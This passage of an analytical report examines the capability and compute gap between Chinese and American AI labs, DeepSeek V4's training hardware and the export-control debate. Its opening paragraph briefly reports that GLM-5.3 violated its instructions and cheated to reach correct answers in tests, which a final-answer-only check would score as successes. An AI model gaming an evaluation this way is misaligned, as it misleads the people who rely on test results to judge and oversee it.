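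*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3 violated its instructions. An evaluator who checks only the final answers would count such cases as successes.

Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, causes a different problem. The student model may be as good as its score suggests, but its makers needed the American model to exist first, so the gap in months is a poor measure of how they would do without it. American companies and security agencies have accused Chinese labs of distilling on a large scale. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), reports Moonshot's reply that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. That reply doesn't settle the matter, because a lab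 can change its architecture and also train on another model's outputs.

佘 also argues that the progress can't all be borrowed, because K3.1 Pro improved after American labs had tightened their defences. This is some evidence against the strongest version of the accusation. But Moonshot could have collected outputs before the defences were tightened, and outsiders don't know how well they work.

Unreleased models distort the measured gap between American and Chinese labs in both directions. If an American lab finishes a model three months before releasing it, and a Chinese lab waits only one month, models released four months apart were finished six months apart. Outsiders can see only the last part of these delays. For instance, Google gave partners its Gemini 4 Argon model 13 days before releasing it publicly. Z.ai said in August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to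 strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

A lab can also weaken a skill on purpose. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The lower score therefore slightly understates what Moonshot can build. The drop was small compared with the improvement over K3, which had scored only 33%.

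### Is the gap closing?

The gap for open models on hacking has narrowed. AISI measured it at six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, then at four to seven months in July 2026. In December, AISI wrote that the gap had broadly held since July.

The gap in general ability shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Raschka's gaps at release rise and fall: 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. The LessWrong post, by contrast, finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. Because two careful methods give opposite results for R1, a trend line through a handful of releases is weak evidence.

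Gaps in points can change even faster. 佘 reports that K3.1 Pro would cut the gap between the best open and closed models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. By 4 December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 came out in between, and Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the index's tests, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

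These are also gaps between open and closed models, not between China and the United States. The two comparisons have been nearly interchangeable because the best open models are Chinese. But Amazon's Ergo is an open American model, about six months behind on Raschka's measure, and some of China's best models are closed.

### What a model's design suggests about scarcity

Unlike benchmark scores, papers describe which resources the lab was trying to save. A design can reduce memory use, communication between chips or arithmetic, and an analyst may be able to infer from this which resource was short.

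DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of whether a model's design reveals the limits of its hardware, because its chip, the H800, is known. One common way to train a large model is to split each layer's calculations among the chips in a server, which must then constantly exchange results. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* explains that DeepSeek avoided this method in training because the H800's links were too slow. Those links run at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. An analyst who knew only the design could have guessed correctly that communication between chips was the bottleneck.

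The same paper shows that a memory-saving design doesn't necessarily mean a lab's chips are short of memory. DeepSeek also compressed the working data that V3 keeps for each token of a conversation to about 70 kilobytes, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But the H800 has as much memory as the standard H100, and the compression makes long conversations cheaper to serve on any chip.

MiniMax's M4 is the most recent case. At a company event in Shanghai on 6 December, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the model 50 out of 100 and said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, describes two of the team's responses. M4 uses sparse attention that includes only about 0.2% of the data in the calculation, or about 2,000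 tokens from a text of a million. MiniMax also used solid-state drives directly in computation for the first time. Drives are far slower than a chip's own memory but much cheaper per gigabyte, which suggests that MiniMax was short of memory as well as processing power.

Yan said that M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months. Nobody can convert that into a number of chips without knowing the length of the texts and the system he was comparing M4 with.

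Yan's remark about computing power is better evidence of scarcity than the design is. It also fits DePue's estimate that MiniMax trained its previous model, M3, on 500 to 600 Blackwell chips, the fewest of the five runs in that study. But a founder disappointed with a model has a reason to blame a shortage, and Yan didn't say which chips were short or for which stage of the work. American companies complain of shortages too. Sam Altman said in February 2025 that OpenAI had run out of GPUs when it launched GPT-4.5.

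Labs with plenty of chips also try to use less computing power, because any saving lets them train a larger model or serve more users. Amazon designs its own AI chips and can buy any that Nvidia sells, yet its Ergo model uses only about 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion weights for each token, or 5%, which makes it nearly as sparse as Kimi K3. Google's Noam Shazeer proposed a way to shrink attention's working data in 2019, years before the export controls.

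A sparse design is therefore very weak evidence of a chip shortage. Choices that would make little sense on a better chip are more informative, such as how DeepSeek split V3 across its chips, or the wide layers China Telecom chose to suit the Ascend 910C. These choices are better evidence of the type of chip a lab used than of how many it had.

### Why capability doesn't reveal compute

A Chinese model as good as GPT-5.5 may not have taken as much compute to train. The formula for training compute requires the model's size and number of training tokens, and neither can be calculated from a benchmark score.

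A model's capability can rise without new pre-training. noze, an Italian technology company, reports in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that Z.ai said it kept GLM-5.2's base model and got all of the improvement from post-training. In two months, Z.ai went from the level of a February model on hacking to somewhere between a March and an April one. K3.1 Pro is likewise a further-trained K3, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). Estimates of pre-training compute would be the same for both models, even though K3 scored 33% on the hacking test and K3.1 Pro scored 81%.

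Post-training also takes compute, sometimes a lot, but a higher score could equally come from better practice problems or a better way of grading the answers. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article in the Interconnects newsletter, suggests that the simplest explanation for how such a small model could match the leading public American ones is that Z.ai is very good at post-training.

Training on another model's outputs further weakens the link between a lab's compute and its models' capability, because the lab benefits from compute that somebody else paid for. Willison lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at $10 per million output tokens. At that price, 10 billion tokens would cost $100,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a model that can produce them.

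Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, or about seven to one. The capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If total capacity grew at that rate and a country's capability depended only on its capacity, China would be about two years behind (2.5² is 6.25), but the measured gaps are three to eight months. Chips that Chinese labs rent abroad may explain some of the difference, and American companies also spread their chips over many more users and competing labs. Better methods and distillation probably contribute too, but the scores don't show how much.

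### Are Chinese labs publishing less?

In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, and said it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models (Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*). Alibaba had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, so this is weaker evidence of a change than it may seem. 佘 points out that between late July and K3.1 Pro's launch, Chinese developers released only small, fast "Flash" models and no flagships. They may have been withholding flagships or may not have had any ready.

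Other labs still release their best work. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after it began selling access. Z.ai added a condition to GLM-5.3's licence requiring some companies with more than $10 billion in revenue to pass a security review before using the model commercially. According to noze, the licence works like an ordinary open one for almost everyone else.

The clearer change is that the reports now leave out more about training. Moonshot gave the number of training tokens for Kimi K2 but not for K3, and China Telecom gave no figure for Xing4.1-Preview. Such omissions hinder estimates of compute much more than measurements of capability, for which the weights are enough.

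Open releases also may not represent the rest of a company's work. According to Chi and Xu, ByteDance has confirmed that it pre-trained its open Seed-OSS series on Chinese chips. But the models behind its popular Doubao app are closed, and ByteDance could have trained them on different chips.

If more Chinese flagship models are closed, like Qwen4-Max, the measured gap between open and closed models will widen even if Chinese labs keep pace. Evaluators would also lose some of their best methods. CAISI keeps its test questions private by downloading Chinese models and running them on its own servers. To test Qwen4-Max, it would have to send those questions to Alibaba.

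## Combining the evidence: the case of DeepSeek V4

As Chinese labs leave more out of their papers, analysts need more evidence that the labs didn't choose to publish. DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, is a good test of how to combine such evidence with the papers. Evidence about which chips trained it comes from a US official, Huawei, a leaked transcript and the model's weights. Most of the apparent contradictions between these sources disappear once an analyst works out which stage of training each claim covers.

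### Sources outside the labs' releases

| Source | Questions it can help answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase tenders | Which chip, how many, who controls them | Mostly from state-linked buyers; the chips may never arrive |
| Stock-exchange filings | How many, and roughly for which stage | Spending rather than chips |
| Trade data | Where chips go, and how many | No user and no exact chip |
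| Court cases | Which chip, how many, whether lawful | Only the people who got caught, often years later |
| Leaks | Any of the five | Hard to authenticate |
| Official statements | Any of the five | Readers can't check them |

Tenders and filings don't help much with V4. State-owned companies such as China Telecom publish tenders for large purchases, but DeepSeek is private and doesn't need to. It hasn't listed its shares either.

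Filings are more useful for Zhipu and MiniMax, which went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish prospectuses. An analyst has to assume a price per chip-hour to convert a company's computing spending into a number of chips. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million a year would rent about 5,700 chips, and at $4, half as many. Company accounts usually separate research spending from the cost of serving customers, so they also give a rough split between training and inference.

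Trade data can reveal chips that nobody has announced. *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), found that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it goes next, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

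The servers that come through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is far too high for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight chips in each, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips.

They treat the gap as proof of smuggling, but customs records don't distinguish a Blackwell server from one with licensed H200s. Still, licensed chips probably explain only a small part of the gap. One company's import of 10,000 H200s, about as many as several large Chinese internet companies have obtained, would account for roughly $500 million. The figures are good evidence that restricted chips reach China in large numbers, but don't show which labs use them.

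For chips that stay outside China, the most useful number is Epoch AI's estimate that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia chips. By DePue's best estimates, V4's two training runs together needed about 3,000 to 4,000 Blackwells, or 1% to 2% of that total. But many of the imports must have been Hoppers, some may have gone on to China, and the estimate doesn't show whether DeepSeek rented any. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies could also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

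Court cases are the best source on legality because prosecutors have to produce invoices and shipping records. DeepSeek has faced several investigations into whether it bought restricted chips through intermediaries in Singapore, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips*. The investigations don't prove that it did, and no court has published such records for V4's chips.

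Governments sometimes release documents as well as statements. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) describes Nvidia records, obtained by the House China committee, that show Nvidia helping DeepSeek use its H800s more efficiently. These records from the supplier confirm DeepSeek's own account of its earlier chips. Nobody has released similar records about V4.

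An official decision can also be mistaken for a legal finding. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a US government panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Neither the panel's approval nor the delay establishes whether DeepSeek broke the law to train V4.

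### The claims in date order

On 23 February a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which were probably in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to release the model as soon as the following week. V4 came out two months later and was DeepSeek's next major release, so it was almost certainly the model the official meant. The official did not say which stages of training used the Blackwell chips.

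That month, Reuters also reported that DeepSeek had given Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to the new model so that Huawei could tune its software. V4 must therefore have been nearly finished by then.

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April with a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The report gives the number of training tokens (32 trillion for V4-Flash and 33 trillion for V4-Pro), the batch sizes and the learning rates, but its description of the pre-training setup doesn't name a chip.

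In the report's most quoted sentence about hardware, which concerns a single method, DeepSeek wrote that it had "validated the fine-grained EP scheme on both NVIDIA GPUs and HUAWEI Ascend NPUs". Expert parallelism (EP) puts a model's experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs. DeepSeek's scheme divides the experts into small groups and transfers the data for the next group while one group calculates.

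DeepSeek reported that this made inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast in general, and up to 1.96 times as fast in cases such as reinforcement learning rollouts, a part of post-training in which the model generates many answers for grading. DeepSeek gave no figure for pre-training and released only the Nvidia version of the code.

Other details in the report suggest that DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips. To make training repeatable, DeepSeek gave each SM its own space for adding up corrections in the attention layers. SM is Nvidia's term for a processing unit within its chips, and only training needs such corrections, so DeepSeek had evidently written training code for Nvidia chips. These details don't show whether the chips were Blackwell or Hopper.

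A few hours after the release, Huawei said that its Ascend 950 systems fully supported V4 and that V4-Flash had been partly trained on its chips. Baptista reported for Reuters that DeepSeek didn't say whether it had trained V4 on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but hasn't commented on whether they were banned, according to Emirates 24/7's *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips*.

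A transcript of a four-hour investor meeting with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, leaked on 23 July. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) dates the meeting to May. In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek's allocation is roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considers equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell-class chips.

Nobody has fully authenticated the transcript. The Low Down, a newsletter that translated parts of it, warned that Liang had not confirmed the recording, and it left out the passages on chip numbers. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript either, but its article in Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek had paused a new funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. That suggests real remarks leaked, though someone could have misheard or changed a number.

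Cunningham estimated that 16,000 Ascend chips running V4-Flash could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day in practice, compared with demand of about 3 to 10 trillion. On these figures, DeepSeek could have served its paying users on Huawei chips and still had some left for post-training.

Liang's ratio of four Ascends to one GB300 is reasonable for inference but overrates the Ascend for training. Cunningham estimates that one GB300 equals eight to ten Ascends for training, which would make the 16,000 chips equivalent to 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

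In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper's report, based on several industry sources, that DeepSeek had so far used Ascend mainly for inference and planned to train its next model on it. The plan would hardly have been news if DeepSeek had already pre-trained V4 on Ascend.

A week later, DePue's study of the weights linked the starting values of both V4 models to Blackwell.

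### How "validated" became "trained entirely"

Many readers learned in April that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Huawei chips. DeepSeek had not claimed this, and Huawei had claimed only part of it, for the smaller model. The coverage went wrong in several ways:

- eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) reported correctly that DeepSeek had verified one method on both platforms, but the headline turned this into a break from Nvidia.
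- Fortune (2026) described Ascend processors as chips "which DeepSeek said it used to train its new model". This attributes Huawei's claim to DeepSeek, extends it to both versions of V4 and drops the word "part".
- Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 avoids Nvidia's supply chain "entirely by training on domestic Ascend chips". The only support it offered was Huawei's statement that its chips could run the model.

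By contrast, Quartz (2026) correctly summarized what was known in April, writing that Huawei's chips had played a role and that nobody outside knew how much of the training they had done.

These outlets may have made the same mistake independently, because "adapted for", "validated on" and "trained on" can all become "built on" in a headline. Anyone who searched for confirmation in May would have found several articles that agreed, but the only evidence behind them was two companies' statements.

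### Counting sources instead of articles

To avoid this, an analyst can weigh the evidence in four steps:

1. Write down which model, version and stage each claim covers. DeepSeek released a further-trained V4-Flash in July, for example, and Huawei's statement from April can't apply to that extra training.
2. Trace each claim to whoever first made it, and group the claims that have the same origin.
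3. For each group, estimate how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.
4. Multiply the odds by that ratio once per group.

The February reports show why the grouping matters. Suppose an analyst starts with a 25% chance that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Blackwell, or odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that an official is four times as likely to make this statement if it's true as if it's false. After the first Reuters article, the odds rise to 4 to 3, or a 57% chance.

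Reuters then repeated the claim in a second article, again attributing it to a senior administration official. The Standard carried that article under the title *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. An analyst who multiplied the odds by four a second time would get 16 to 3, or 84%. Counting The Decoder's report of the claim, which cited Reuters, would give 64 to 3, or 96%.

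But once the official had spoken, these articles would have appeared whether or not the official was right. Each one therefore has a ratio of one, and the chance stays at 57%. Reuters also quoted two former White House officials, but their comments don't change the chance either, because they were reacting to the claim.

The weights are a separate source, since nothing the official said could affect a model's starting values. If a Blackwell trace is ten times as likely when the lab also pre-trained on Blackwell as when it didn't, the odds rise to 40 to 3, or 93%. The ratio is no higher than ten because a lab can create weights on one chip and train them on another. All of these ratios are guesses, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones, but counting one official as three sources would be a mistake with any of them.

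The Information's report on smuggled Blackwell chips relied on unnamed people, some of whom may have worked for the same government, so it should probably count for something, but less than a fully independent source. DeepSeek and Huawei worked closely together on V4, so their statements aren't fully independent either.

The table applies these steps to the main claims. The last column is a judgement of how likely each claim is, given all the evidence.

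| Claim | Source | Stage covered | Independence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell | US official, via Reuters | Not given | One official, repeated widely | High for most of pre-training |
| The chips were in Inner Mongolia | Same official | None | Same source | Moderate to low |
| One expert-parallel method works on both Nvidia and Ascend | *DeepSeek-V4* | Inference and rollouts | DeepSeek's own tests | Very high |
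| Ascend did part of V4-Flash's training | Huawei, via Baptista | Not given | Huawei sells the chips | Fairly high |
| DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips | Leaked transcript, via Cunningham | None | One unconfirmed document | Moderate |
| V4's weights started on Blackwell | Unemployment Labs | Initialization | Independent of the others | Very high for Flash, high for Pro |
| DeepSeek trained V4 entirely on Ascend | Tom's Hardware | All | Derived from company statements | Very low |

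### Which combinations of hardware fit

The official's claim and Huawei's claim are compatible if they are about different stages. The table sets out the main possibilities.

| Hardware for V4 | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| Blackwell for pre-training, Ascend for some of V4-Flash's post-training | Yes, and it's the most likely |
| Blackwell at the start, Hopper for much of pre-training, Ascend for some of V4-Flash's post-training | Yes, if the official's account was incomplete |
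| Blackwell at the start, Ascend for part of V4-Flash's pre-training | Yes, but unlikely |
| Nvidia chips for all training | Only if Huawei's claim was false |
| V4-Pro on Nvidia, V4-Flash on Ascend from the first step | No |
| Ascend or Hopper for everything | No |

The Blackwell trace in the weights is strongest for V4-Flash. This conflicts with a guess by a reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's article in April, who suggested that DeepSeek had trained V4-Pro on Nvidia chips and V4-Flash on Huawei's. The guess was a sensible way to reconcile the statements at the time, but it can be right only if DePue's result is wrong.

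Huawei most plausibly contributed to post-training, because DeepSeek did much of it in separate pieces. DeepSeek first trained a specialist model for each area, such as mathematics or coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. Ascend chips could have handled one specialist, or only generated answers for grading, without the main training run depending on them. Huawei's claim would then be true even if its share of the work was tiny.

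It's harder to rule out that some of V4-Flash's pre-training ran on Ascend chips. The run trained 13 billion active parameters on 32 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On 16,000 Ascend 910Cs at 30% utilization, the whole run would have taken about eight days. Even at the 11.67% utilization that the Shenzhen team started from, it would have taken about three weeks. DeepSeek's reported allocation was therefore large enough, provided DeepSeek already had the chips during pre-training.

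The dates make this unlikely for the Ascend 950. Huawei planned to begin mass production of the 950PR, the first chip in that series, in April 2026, according to *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch*, but V4 was nearly finished in February. DeepSeek said in April that V4-Pro's price could fall once Ascend 950 systems were running at scale in the second half of the year. Huawei may have supplied early samples, but probably not thousands of them.

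The 910C was available in time, but it doesn't support the FP8 format that DeepSeek trains in, as Cunningham notes. DeepSeek could have used a 16-bit format instead. But it wrote that it wanted pre-training, post-training and inference to agree bit for bit, and Nvidia and Huawei chips are unlikely to round in exactly the same way. That is also an argument against mixing chips in post-training, though a much weaker one if Ascend chips worked on separate parts of it. Huawei also didn't mention pre-training, though it had every reason to, since that would have been a far more impressive claim.

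The evidence on the chips' location is weaker. Only the official placed them in Inner Mongolia, and described that location as "likely". V4-Flash and V4-Pro match different kinds of Blackwell machine, so DeepSeek may have used two clusters in different places, and the official could have been right about only one. For example, DeepSeek might have used smuggled B200s in China and rented GB200s abroad. There's no direct evidence for this, but it would fit both The Information's report and the large supply of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

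### Records that would settle it

Huawei could settle part of the question by saying which stage of training used its chips. If it said that Ascend chips were used only for rollouts for V4-Flash, there would be almost no reason to think that they were used for any pre-training.

The most useful record would be the log from the software that assigns jobs to DeepSeek's chips. It would list the type and number of chips and the hours for each job. This would show whether pre-training ran on Blackwell alone or on a mixture of Blackwell and Hopper, and how large Huawei's share was. Instead of the whole log, DeepSeek could release a table of chip-hours by stage, like the one it published for V3, with a column added for chip type. That would be enough if readers trusted it.

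DeepSeek could also provide evidence that requires less trust by releasing two consecutive saved states from the middle of pre-training, along with the training code and the data it used between them. DeepSeek says that its training software is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give exactly the same result. Other researchers could therefore repeat that step on Blackwell, Hopper and Ascend chips and see which one reproduced the second state bit for bit. They might need a large cluster, and the test would cover only that part of the run. But the evidence would be very hard to fake, and states from several points in the run would show whether DeepSeek had changed chips along the way.

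None of these records would show whether DeepSeek obtained the chips legally. Investigators would need either the rental contract or the chips' serial numbers and Nvidia's record of who first bought them.

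## How the findings are used in the export-control debate

Policymakers rarely have records like these, so they rely on weaker evidence. People who disagree about export controls often accept the same findings but draw different conclusions from them. Some think the controls are futile, others think they work but leak, and others think they mainly help China's own chipmakers. The table shows how supporters of each view can interpret three of the findings.

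| Finding | "Controls are futile" | "Controls work but leak" | "Controls speed up Chinese chips" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies' recent models started on Blackwell | Labs get the best chips anyway | Labs got some chips, through gaps the US can close | Labs still prefer Nvidia, so selling to them would hold Huawei back |
| Tencent trained a model on H20s, which were legal at the time | Software makes up for weaker chips | Tencent needed far more chips to do it | Every H20 sold was a lost sale for Huawei |
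| China Telecom pre-trained a model on Ascend | Labs can do without Nvidia | Ascend takes more work and is less efficient | The controls gave Huawei customers |

### Are the controls futile?

In *Whack-a-Chip: The Futility of Hardware-Centric Export Controls*, Gupta and colleagues argue that Chinese labs obtain restricted chips anyway, and that better software lets them train strong models on the chips they are allowed to buy. Gupta and colleagues don't expect stricter limits to help, because chipmakers can earn a lot by selling chips just below any limit. When the US restricted the RTX 4090 gaming card, for example, Nvidia made a version for China called the RTX 4090D.

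The first half of this argument needs evidence that labs get restricted chips in useful numbers despite the controls, and *Whack-a-Chip* doesn't offer much. It describes three routes as evasion: stockpiling chips before a ban, buying them from smugglers or through other companies, and renting them over the internet. But stockpiling is legal, and most renting was legal at the time. Tencent used A100s for HunyuanDiT, but it could have bought them before October 2022, while Nvidia could still sell them in China. The only chips in the case study that Nvidia could never sell in China are the eight H100s in the GameGen-X paper, which doesn't mention Tencent.

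DePue's study is much better evidence, because it links recent models from four leading companies to Blackwell. His best estimates for the five training runs add up to fewer than 10,000 chips, though the companies may have many more. To show that the controls are futile, an analyst would also need to know how many chips these companies would have bought without the controls, which can't be learned from model weights.

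The second half of the argument rests on Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent trained on H20s. Training its 52 billion active parameters on about 7 trillion tokens takes about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 35% utilization, a 90-day run would need about 800 H100s or 5,400 H20s. So software didn't make up for the restriction, although a company as large as Tencent could afford the extra chips. Gupta and colleagues call the model state-of-the-art, but they compare it with open models (Llama 3.1, Mixtral-8x22B and DeepSeek-V2), which doesn't show that H20s were enough to match the best closed American models of the time.

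People also disagree about what the controls are for. Most of the techniques that Gupta and colleagues credit are available to everyone, and several, such as bfloat16 and DeepSpeed, came from American companies. A lab with ten times as many chips can use the same techniques on all of them. Better software therefore doesn't defeat the controls if the aim is to keep the United States ahead, because it helps both sides. It does erode them if they are meant to stop China from ever reaching some fixed level of capability, such as a militarily useful one, because each year the same level takes fewer chips.

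Gupta and colleagues would prefer that the US government identify harmful uses of AI, maintain benchmarks for them, and train its own models on limited hardware to learn what Chinese labs could achieve. This would give the government better warning of what Chinese models can do, but it wouldn't slow their development.

### Do they work but leak?

John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, supports tighter enforcement. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he welcomed the November rule on remote access as a step towards closing "dangerous export control loopholes China has been exploiting for years".

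This view depends on findings that the controls hold Chinese labs back and that restricted chips reach them through gaps that enforcement could close. Supporters have three kinds of evidence for the first finding.

Alibaba, Tencent and several other developers still show only traces of Hopper use, which would make sense if export controls had kept Blackwell chips from them. But labs everywhere keep older chips in use for years, and a model released in mid-2026 may have started training in 2025. Applying DePue's method to open models that American, European and Korean labs released in the same months would provide a comparison group, which is currently missing. If most of those models started on Blackwell, the controls probably caused the Chinese labs' delay in moving to it, whereas mostly Hopper use would mean the Chinese labs were not behind the others in switching.

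People in the debate also cite complaints of scarcity, such as the one from MiniMax's founder about M4. These complaints are probably sincere, but they don't show what caused the scarcity. American labs complain of shortages too, and Beijing's hold on H200 imports explains some of the shortage in China.

The difficulty of switching to Ascend is the best supported of the three, because engineers have measured it in the Shenzhen team's kernel rewriting and in DeepSeek's operating figures. Switching will get easier, though, because DeepSeek has published its Ascend tools and the next lab can skip much of that work.

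The evidence on gaps in the controls is much weaker, because the published material shows that labs used restricted chips but not how they got them. This matters for policy because customs inspections and chip tracking would help if the labs' Blackwells were smuggled, but not if the labs rented them from lawful data centres in Malaysia, where the chips were supposed to be.

### Do they speed up China's own chips?

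Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that the controls help his Chinese competitors. In May 2025 he called them "a failure" and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Nvidia would gain from looser controls, but his argument could still be right.

The evidence for this view is the growing list of domestic training runs, including those by China Telecom and Meituan and those for ByteDance's Seed-OSS models. DeepSeek also reportedly plans to train its next model on Ascend. These runs show that Chinese chips can train large models, but the argument also depends on showing that the labs would have switched later, or not at all, if they could have kept buying from Nvidia.

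China Telecom is weak evidence for that, because it is state-backed and Beijing has long wanted domestic chips. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the October 2022 controls, although the US had already restricted Huawei itself when the chip launched. Meituan is better evidence, because a private food-delivery company has less reason to put up with a difficult chip if it can buy a better one.

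US controls restrict China's access to both advanced chips and the equipment for making them, so they raise demand for Huawei's Ascend chips while limiting how many Huawei can make. A lab's report on a successful training run isn't enough to separate these two effects.

In January 2026 the US made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200s to China, which provided a rough test of whether looser controls would slow Huawei by drawing away some of its customers. Beijing held up most of the imports, and Chinese labs kept announcing models trained on domestic chips. Beijing can evidently restrict purchases that Washington allows, so further loosening is less likely to slow Huawei down.

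In 2024 Gupta and colleagues predicted that China's biggest hurdle would be writing software that uses its chips properly. The kernel work by DeepSeek, China Telecom and the Shenzhen team is aimed at this problem. Their work fits the view that the controls are pushing Chinese engineers to solve it, though Huawei would have wanted better software for its chips even without the controls.

### What the law says about renting chips abroad

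A Blackwell trace is as consistent with renting chips abroad as with smuggling, so it doesn't prove smuggling. *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026) raised the possibility of renting within days of DePue's study. Whether the rental was lawful depends mainly on when it happened.

US export law was written for things that cross borders, such as hardware and software. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Malaysian company could therefore import Blackwell chips and rent them to a lab in Shenzhen, even though shipping the same chips to Shenzhen would have required a licence.

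This freedom didn't extend to chips shipped to Chinese companies' own foreign subsidiaries, and other rules could apply if the work was for the military. BIS has since questioned whether some earlier rentals were legal.

The November rule requires a licence above 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster describes several provisions that make this limit harder to avoid:

- A company can't split the work between sites, because the limit applies to the total across "linked data centers" that share work over a network. Three linked sites with 200 B200s each for Chinese customers provide 21.6 million TPP, so they are over the limit even though each site alone is under it.
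- A later change of use counts. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and then offers them to a Chinese lab, the rule can apply even if the current owner had no part in the original sale.
- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need a licence whoever the customers are, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States.

By DePue's best estimates, all five Blackwell runs would have exceeded the limit if each lab rented its chips from a single data centre. Even 500 B200s, the low end for the smallest run, come to 18 million TPP. But the labs released all six models before the rule took effect on 19 November, so it can't have made their training illegal. The 90-day grace period for existing data centres ends on 17 February 2027.

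The same trace in a model that a lab starts in March 2027 would be more suspicious, but the lab could still have a lawful explanation, such as a licensed data centre, a cluster below the limit, or a data centre in the United States. An analyst would have to check each of these before suggesting that anyone had broken the law.

### How many restricted chips are in China?

SemiAnalysis has published the largest estimate of how many restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Nanos and colleagues put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts, measured by the electricity the chips need. If each chip takes 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about 750,000 to 1 million chips.

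To make the estimate, Nanos and colleagues compare the chips leaving the countries that make them with the chips and data centres reported outside China. Far more chips leave than those reports account for, and the researchers conclude that many of the missing ones went to China.

Outsiders can check only part of this. The roughly 220,000 chips implied by the public trade figures for 2026 would need 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts, less than a third of the total. The rest depends on earlier years and on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. Nanos and colleagues believe that chips re-exported from the United States are the largest source, but give no public figure for these chips.

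Every other error in the data also affects an estimate based on missing chips. Chips in warehouses or unreported data centres could look like chips in China. The estimate also depends on how it treats licensed chips. The roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which US law treats as part of China, would by themselves need about 0.9 to 1.2 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues call the chips in their estimate restricted and present them as smuggled, so they presumably left out licensed ones, but the published article doesn't show how.

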